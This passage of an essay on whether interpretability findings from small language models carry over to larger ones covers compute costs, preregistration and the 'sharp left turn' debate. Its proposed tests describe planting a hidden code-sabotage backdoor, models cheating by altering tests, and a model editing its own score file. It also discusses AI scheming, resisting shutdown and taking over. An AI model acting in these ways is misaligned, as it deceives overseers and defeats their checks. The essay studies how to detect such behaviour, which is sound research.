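These tests need small models that differ from the large one in little besides size, with checkpoints (saved copies) from early in training. Tigges and colleagues chose Pythia because no other family offered checkpoints at so many sizes, and they left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only family with early enough checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved 11 in the first 512 updates, whereas OLMo's first public checkpoint comes after 1,000 updates, or about 4 billion tokens.

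The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, about 1/45 of the total in Marin's largest model. Pythia also uses the standard attention design, while most deployed frontier models share components between heads, according to Venkatesh. Many researchers have already examined Pythia, which leaves few well-known circuits and heads whose measurements could still be predicted blind.

Google's Gemma 3 family is a partial alternative. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of the models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. For four layers at matching relative depths in each model, it also provides copies trained from different random seeds, so researchers can measure how much two extractions from the same model differ. A forecaster could fit a trend to the four smaller models and predict a property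 of the largest, but could not predict when anything forms during training, because Google has not released Gemma 3's training checkpoints.

### The cost of looking inside

*Circuits.* The most direct way to find a circuit is to test every connection, running the model twice for each. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that this took 5 hours on an A100, a data-center processor, for one prompt in GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters). The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads and MLPs. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model has 2,352 heads and MLPs, compared with 756 in GPT-2 Large, and uses about 30 times as many parameters per token. On a processor that could hold the model, the same search would take nearly 300 times as long, or two months for one prompt.

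Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once, which took less than 10 seconds in the same comparison. For features, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that gradient methods took about 24 hours on 2,000 prompts, while testing features one at a time took about 200 hours. But the estimates can mislead: *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of very small transformers, found that near the end of training the estimates ran opposite to the effects measured directly. Memory is also a limit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that one method could not run on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, even on a processor with 80 gigabytes. Tigges and colleagues left out the two largest Pythia models because of cost.

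Researchers often extract features with a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from a few features at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used about 300 processor-hours on runs and tuning for one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature also contributes to all later layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained one for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight processors.

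The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, because each feature writes to its own layer and every later one. A 16-layer model needs 136 sets of output weights, and a 48-layer model needs 1,176. McDougall and colleagues released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Even with that limit, the whole Gemma Scope 2 release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

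Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the previous suite took about 15 percent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The same share of the compute for Marin's 535-billion run would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOPs, enough to train Delphi's 25-billion-parameter model four times.

These figures explain why there are few predictions about features and whole circuits in large models, but not why predictions that take little compute to test go untested. Scoring induction heads, for example, takes one short run of the model per checkpoint.

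### Recipes that change along with size

Venkatesh had to ablate 22 heads to ruin induction in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and 28 in a 6.9-billion-parameter one. A forecaster who had studied these results might predict about 28 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but the actual number is 6. Size can't explain the difference, and the two families differ in several other ways. Venkatesh writes that isolating the effect of the shared attention design would require matched models trained with and without it.

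Successive commercial models can differ in data, design and reinforcement learning as well as size. If the source and target differ in five ways, changing one at a time would require at least four intermediate models, some perhaps as expensive as the target. Mixture-of-experts designs also make individual experiments harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation in one layer may change which experts later layers select, so a researcher can't easily separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the change in experts.

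This plausibly puts researchers off, because a test is hard to write up when nobody can explain why it failed, but that is an inference. The objection is weaker for arguments about AI safety, which depend on lessons from small models holding when the training recipe changes as well as when size does. A failure counts against those arguments whether size or recipe caused it.

### No agreed score for "the same mechanism"

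Barez and colleagues call the lack of standard evaluation a persistent challenge, with different methods using incompatible metrics. They propose their own framework but concede that its thresholds may lack theoretical grounding. One of its measures divides the range of a result across reasonable settings by the average result. If three settings give circuits of 20, 30 and 40 heads, the value is 20/30, or 0.67. A forecast that the circuit will grow by a quarter can't be tested until someone chooses a setting, because changing the setting can change the circuit's size by more than that.

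The choice can also determine the result of the test, as it did for the name circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium. Several circuits can fit one behavior equally well.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* set numerical thresholds for success before the analysis, and credits three of its most useful results to failures those thresholds revealed. So a forecaster can register her own score without waiting for the field to agree on one. Disagreement about the score mainly makes her result less valuable, since a critic can still say she measured the wrong thing.

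### Preregistration's short history in machine learning

Organizers held a preregistration workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020 and 2021, after a small trial in computer vision in 2019. Researchers submitted a protocol, reviewers judged its argument and design, and the researchers ran the experiments after acceptance. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues argued in *The pre-registration workshop* that the field typically rewards only positive results, so groups omit their failures and others unknowingly repeat them.

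PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers. Many are about images and video, and only one mentions language models in its title. The organizers reported many requests for a second edition, but dblp's bibliography page, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, lists no workshop after 2021. It is unclear why the series ended. Conferences did not require pre-registration for publication, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues still don't.

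Individual researchers have since revived preregistration, often using files in version control. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports a negative result. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) lists its registered predictions, including one about how an effect changes with model size, alongside the results.

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) comes closer to a test of continuity. Li and Sreedhar trained models with 11.5 million parameters on web text. By step 925, one model had learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he", and it scored 0.94 on such prompts. By step 3,500 it scored close to zero, although the training text still contained the evidence for the rule. They committed their predictions to version control before looking at public Pythia models with 70 million to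 1.4 billion parameters. As predicted, the smaller models lost the rule more completely, with a rank correlation of 0.894 between size and final score.

The figure of 0.894 is weaker evidence than it seems. Five models give exactly this value if the two smallest collapse in the predicted order and the other three tie, which fits the report that the collapse was gone by 410 million parameters. A random order would produce this pattern once in 20 tries. Two more exact predictions missed, one by only 0.008, and Li and Sreedhar list both as failures. The comparison concerns behavior rather than internals, but it shows that two people with public checkpoints can make blind predictions across a hundredfold range of size.

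### What researchers gain and lose

Exploratory findings are easy to publish in interpretability. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* criticizes the accumulation of claims such as "this head is an induction head", which a skeptical reader can't tell apart from a story fitted to noise. The evidence that failed predictions are harder to publish comes from neighboring fields. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes publication bias in both psychology and machine learning. Vaccaro recounts that in one large psychology replication project, 97 percent of the original studies reported significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did.

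*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), written as a dialogue, is more doubtful. One speaker says that nobody knows whether reviewers are biased against negative results in language research, where such results are harder to establish and may deserve a higher bar. The speaker also warns that preregistration could worsen publication bias by pushing researchers toward predictions that are sure to succeed. In continuity research, one such prediction would be that larger models have induction heads.

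Company priorities may also play a part. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It is unknown whether such incentives have stopped any particular continuity test, so they are the most speculative of the explanations.

### Two reasons not to worry

A young field may be right to explore before registering predictions. Aoyama and colleagues could not have registered their law before training the models that suggested it, and a forecast made with an untried measuring tool mostly tests the tool. Vaccaro proposes that researchers explore freely, but label the exploration as such and disclose how many pilot versions they tried. Disclosure matters most when experiments are easy to rerun. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates,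 and the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The case for exploring first is good for new phenomena but much weaker for a continuity claim that people already rely on in arguments about safety.

Laboratories may also run such tests privately. A developer has smaller sibling models, early checkpoints and the full recipe before a large run begins. OpenAI privately predicted one aspect of behavior, GPT-4's loss, but it is only a guess that companies do the same for internals. If they do, outsiders can't distinguish a company that ran one test and passed from one that ran ten and mentioned only the one that worked.

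### What open runs and dated files change

Marin's training runs are open, so access is not an obstacle. Hall describes predictions of loss, but someone outside the team could register a prediction about internals before the next run, using the small models from the scaling-law fit as source models. Recipe changes between Marin runs and the compute needed to extract features would still be obstacles, and the team would have to keep early checkpoints.

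Dated prediction files like the forum author's show whether the forecast came first if someone independent records the date. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the exact second its authors froze their plan and a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a character. But the authors kept the plan in a private repository and acknowledge that no one outside confirmed the time. The hash proves that a copy matches the frozen plan, but not when they wrote it.

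Posting the hash publicly before training would fix this, and it could work for closed models too. A company could post the hash of a forecast about its next model's circuits without revealing anything about the design, then publish the forecast with the result. If it posted ten hashes but published only one forecast, everyone could see that it had withheld the other nine.

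## Which results would persuade skeptics of continuity

A correct forecast of a larger model's internals won't persuade skeptics of continuity if they expected the same result, so which results would persuade them depends on what they doubt. Some think lessons from weaker systems will fail at a particular step, and others doubt that the tools for looking inside a model find real mechanisms at all.

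### What the skeptics doubt

The best-known doubt about a particular step comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he expects some AI to become good enough at subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, to threaten the whole world. He argues that its abilities will carry over to these subjects but the good conduct that developers trained into it will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". In his example, a company called OpenMind trains systems that pursue goals described in English, let operators remove them from games and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the systems still judge facts accurately, as the company taught them to, but start resisting shutdown.

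Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so capable systems end up thinking in similar ways. He thinks nothing comparable pulls their goals toward what the developers want. He compares this with evolution, which selected apes for leaving descendants and produced humans, who invented contraception once they could reason.

Soares and Yudkowsky extended the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after, and note that developers can run tests only before. Similarly, making your co-worker Bob mock dictator of a town would tell you little about whether he would make a good real dictator, because the townspeople could still beat him up. Developers could try to read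 an AI's mind and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would rest on an untested theory of how minds change as they become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those changes to be large, especially if AIs build their own successors. In effect, they deny mechanistic continuity at the step from before to after, where a mistake would be fatal.

The other doubt is about the tools for understanding models. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* notes that researchers have a model's weights, but describes "a huge gap" between having them and understanding what the model does. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a deeper problem, that some of the functions networks compute may have no short explanation. Even in small models, several circuits can fit the same behavior.

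In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write flawed code also began to call themselves Nazis, which suggests that models represent many kinds of good conduct together. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a positive update, "albeit a minor one". They discount the result because a "goodness" direction might instead track something that usually goes with goodness, such as social consensus, and because a model can have a concept of goodness without acting on it.

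### Why others expect the lessons to carry over

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2022) agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. He also denies that training has to bridge a drastic shift from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training as ability gradually rises. In his view, researchers can study in advance how an AI might learn to look aligned in order to deceive them. He still sees a good chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity.

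Quintin Pope is much more optimistic, putting the chance of "pure AI doom" at less than 1 percent in *The conscience of AI*, an Oregon State University profile from his time as a doctoral student there. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities took off for a reason that does not apply to AI. Animals learn far faster than evolution changes their genes, but until humans developed culture, almost all of that learning was lost with each generation. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar supply of wasted learning to draw on. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that applying this standard consistently would rule out nearly every historical comparison.

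Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. He makes one major exception, for techniques that depend on the details of a model's internals, such as mechanistic interpretability. He thinks different architectures probably have different kinds of circuit. So a person can be optimistic about alignment and still doubt mechanistic continuity, and evidence for mechanistic continuity would not support every kind of optimism about alignment.

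Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control. According to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that counting the ways a model could be a schemer provides no evidence about what training will produce. They are answering a common argument for expecting AIs to scheme, that is, to behave well during training while planning to seize power later. According to that argument, there are more ways to be a schemer because schemers can have almost any goal, while honest models need benign ones.

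In a more recent reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, see no sharp line between before and after. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They argue that developers will be able to notice and fix problems throughout that middle range, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

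Soares had partly answered this complaint in 2022. He wrote that if a model answered moral questions as well as it answers other questions, he would not count that as evidence that alignment is easy. He admitted that people who are skeptical now will probably stay skeptical until it is too late, and called this inconvenient. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he only hoped to recognize those thresholds when he saw them, so nobody can test that prediction.

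In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says that people worried about AI often treat an AI's bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behavior there as evidence that it is easy. Carlsmith thinks they should count both.

### How much a result should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If someone believes a continuity claim with probability c, then after a result she should believe it with probability

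c × p / (c × p + (1 − c) × q),

where p is the chance of that result if the claim is true and q is the chance of it if the claim is false. Suppose she starts at 25 percent. She hears that a larger model has induction heads, a result that she thought 90 percent likely if the claim is true and 80 percent likely if it is false. Her belief becomes 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.6), or about 27 percent. A skeptic also expects induction heads, so finding them hardly matters. A result with chances of 60 and 10 percent would take her to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.075), or about 67 percent.

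| Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 80 percent | 27 percent | 14 percent |
| 60 percent | 10 percent | 67 percent | 13 percent |

The safe prediction can do little to support continuity, but its failure would be reasonable evidence against it, lowering the skeptic's belief to 14 percent. The riskier prediction could provide useful evidence either way, but she gives it only a 22.5 percent chance of success. If she averages her belief after success and after failure, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, she still gets 25 percent, and the same holds for any test she could be offered.

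Successful predictions that skeptics also expected could in principle add up. Ten independent results, each with a 90 percent chance if continuity holds and an 80 percent chance if it doesn't, would raise a skeptic's confidence in continuity from 25 to 52 percent. But such results are rarely independent. After seeing induction heads in five models, a skeptic expects them in the sixth almost as confidently as a believer does, so finding them there barely changes her view. Much of the evidence shouldn't change Soares's view at all. If the break comes at one threshold, he and a believer should give the same odds for every result below it, so no number of those results would favor either view.

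A result also persuades a skeptic less if she doubts the tools. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the measurement will show a success whatever is inside the model. Then the chances of 60 and 10 percent become 68 and 28 percent, and a success raises her confidence in continuity only to 45 percent. If she puts that chance of a false success at 50 percent, her confidence rises only to 33 percent. Running the tool on untrained models and on models with a known, planted mechanism can therefore persuade this kind of skeptic more than another success with an unchecked tool.

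### What a persuasive result needs

Both sides have to state the prediction and their odds before the measurement, because a skeptic who hears the result first may sincerely believe she expected it. The skeptic has to give her own odds, since a believer who guesses them will probably overstate how surprised she would be. Christiano wished that Yudkowsky would make concrete predictions, and Barnett and colleagues made a similar complaint three years later.

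One researcher's change of mind shows why the earlier expectation matters. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports that in 2022 its author might have given a non-negligible probability that models able to reason at length, with vast knowledge of AI training, would scheme. The author became less worried because the written reasoning of current models shows no trace of scheming in ordinary training environments, even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers did not train its reasoning to look harmless. This is the right kind of evidence, since it concerns deception and could have come out differently. But the 2022 expectation is a recollection, and the models' written reasoning may leave out some of their computation.

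The result should also concern internals that bear on goals, deception or the choice of action, because Soares expects a break in the part of the model that governs how it uses its abilities. He predicts that the abilities themselves will carry over, because all capable systems learn similar lessons about thinking. Finding the same mechanisms for induction, arithmetic or picking the right name in small and large models therefore wouldn't count against his view.

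A persuasive test also has to cover a gain in ability or a change in training, because skeptics doubt that continuity holds through such changes. Comparing two models that differ only in size isolates the effect of size but doesn't address that doubt. According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), people disagree about whether ability or alignment generalizes further partly because they make different assumptions about how much humans supervise the AI. It is therefore also worth testing whether predictions hold when a model moves from close supervision to long unsupervised work.

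Finally, the researchers have to repeat the test over several generations, with a new forecast each time. Suppose a skeptic gives continuity a 25 percent chance, and each forecast has a 60 percent chance of succeeding if continuity holds and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Two independent successes would raise the skeptic's estimate to 92 percent. Two successes and a failure would raise it to 84 percent, and one of each to only 47, so a failure can undo much of the gain from a single success. Repetition also helps with the strong selection effects that Carlsmith mentions in the evidence that models represent things in ways people can understand. If researchers register the test for every generation in advance, they can't publish only the successes.

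### Three candidates

One test is whether a recipe for detecting a hidden habit still works after a new kind of training. An outside team trains some copies of each new generation of a model to insert security flaws into code under a secret condition. The forecaster developed her recipe on an earlier generation, and it specifies which prompts to contrast, which relative depth to read and where to set the cutoff. The new generation has gone through a stage of reinforcement learning that the earlier one did not. She predicts that a detector built with the same recipe, without any examples of the habit, will flag at least 90 percent of the flawed answers before the model writes them, with at most 1 percent false alarms. The detector must also beat a classifier that reads only the text. A skeptic could reasonably think this prediction fairly likely to come true, because a planted habit may leave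 a cleaner trace than a goal that a model developed on its own.

Skeptics would be more persuaded by a correct forecast about the decision to cheat on tasks the smaller model cannot do. Models sometimes pass a coding task by altering the tests instead of fixing the program. In the smaller source model, researchers look for a direction that is active just before the model does this, and check that damping it reduces the cheating. They then use the same method to find a direction in the larger target model. For tasks that the source never completes and the target often does, the forecaster predicts that damping this direction will cut cheating by 40 to 60 percent and lower honest successes by at most 3 points, while damping a random direction will do neither. The graders should not know which answers came from the altered model, and they should count every form of cheating, since the target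 may have invented new ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss staged tests partly because being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it. A test can reproduce this difference safely. Researchers tell the source model that it can edit a file containing its own scores, and learn which internal signal precedes editing the file or leaving it alone. The target model works in a sealed environment where nobody mentions the file, so it has to discover over several steps that it can edit the file. The forecaster predicts that in at least 85 percent of runs, the signal will show which choice the target model will make before it acts. The signal should also predict the choice more accurately than always guessing the more common one.

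The odds below are only illustrations, since the two sides would have to supply their own. The last two columns are for someone whose starting probability is 25 percent.

| Test | Believer's odds | Skeptic's odds | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden habit | 70 percent | 30 percent | 44 percent | 13 percent |
| Cheating | 60 percent | 10 percent | 67 percent | 13 percent |
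| Opportunity found by the model | 50 percent | 5 percent | 77 percent | 15 percent |

The third test would be the most persuasive, but it is also the most likely to fail for reasons that don't bear on continuity. For example, the target may never notice the file, and the registration should specify that this outcome is inconclusive.

### What should shake a believer

Someone who is 75 percent confident in the continuity claim should drop to 57 percent if the cheating test fails. That is a real change, but she would still think the claim more likely true than false. To move her as far as a success moves the skeptic, a result has to be six times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. For example, a result with a 60 percent chance if the claim is false and a 10 percent chance if it is true would take her from 75 to 33 percent.

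One result against continuity might be a detector recipe that works in three generations of models, with an AUROC near 0.97, but falls to about 0.5 (chance) in the fourth, while the models' outward behavior keeps improving on every safety test. If a detector trained afresh on labeled examples from the fourth generation still worked, the information would be present but represented differently. If a second team then found the same thing in another model of that generation, believers in continuity could not defend their claim by attributing the failure to a change in the training recipe, since the arguments for optimism need lessons to survive such changes.

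Believers in behavioral continuity need a test too. Pope proposes picking an alignment technique and a capability advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He calls this measurement very important and says researchers could start at once. Suppose they defined catastrophic interference in advance as the technique losing more than half its effect, then drew 20 pairs. If only 1 pair in 100 interfered that badly, about 1 in 1,000 such samples would contain three or more bad pairs. Someone who expects none should change her mind a great deal if three appeared.

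### The objection that the threshold is different

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all these successes and still object that no test on a model too weak to be dangerous can settle what happens when a model becomes dangerous. They compare the situation to Newtonian mechanics, which predicted almost everything people could observe but would have failed for a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light.

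Several writers have tried to shrink the gap. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single fatal threshold. A commenter on the essay replies that an AI with a 10 percent chance of taking over might try early and so give a warning, but an AI with a 95 percent chance would still be in a significantly new environment. Carlsmith, who calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes", points out that researchers can study analogous transitions on safe inputs. The test with the score file does this. But he also notes that safe inputs become scarcer as models become more capable, and that later steps will also be first tries.

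These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. The value of the tests then depends on how likely a lesson that has held up to the threshold is to hold past it. Suppose a skeptic puts this at 50 percent and assumes that a lesson that fails earlier will also fail at the threshold. Her confidence that the lesson will hold past the threshold is then half her belief in continuity below it. It starts at about 13 percent, rises to 33 after a success in the cheating test and can never exceed 50. If she instead puts the chance at 2 percent, no series of successes can raise her confidence above 2 percent, and only a theory of what changes at the threshold could persuade her.

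A failed continuity test is useful whatever one believes about the threshold. If a detector for deception stops working between two harmless generations, a developer has no good reason to trust it at the dangerous step. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of the book's supplement, argues that warning signs don't help people who don't know what to do with them. But a failed test is more useful than a general warning because it identifies a particular tool that developers should stop relying on.

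The tests also help build the kind of predictive theory that skeptics say is missing. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. A theory of how a model's internals change with ability and training could become strong only by making predictions that might fail. Small errors in Newton's theory, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, gave advance warning of its limits. A registered series of tests would record even small errors as misses, as with the prediction that Li and Sreedhar missed by 0.008.
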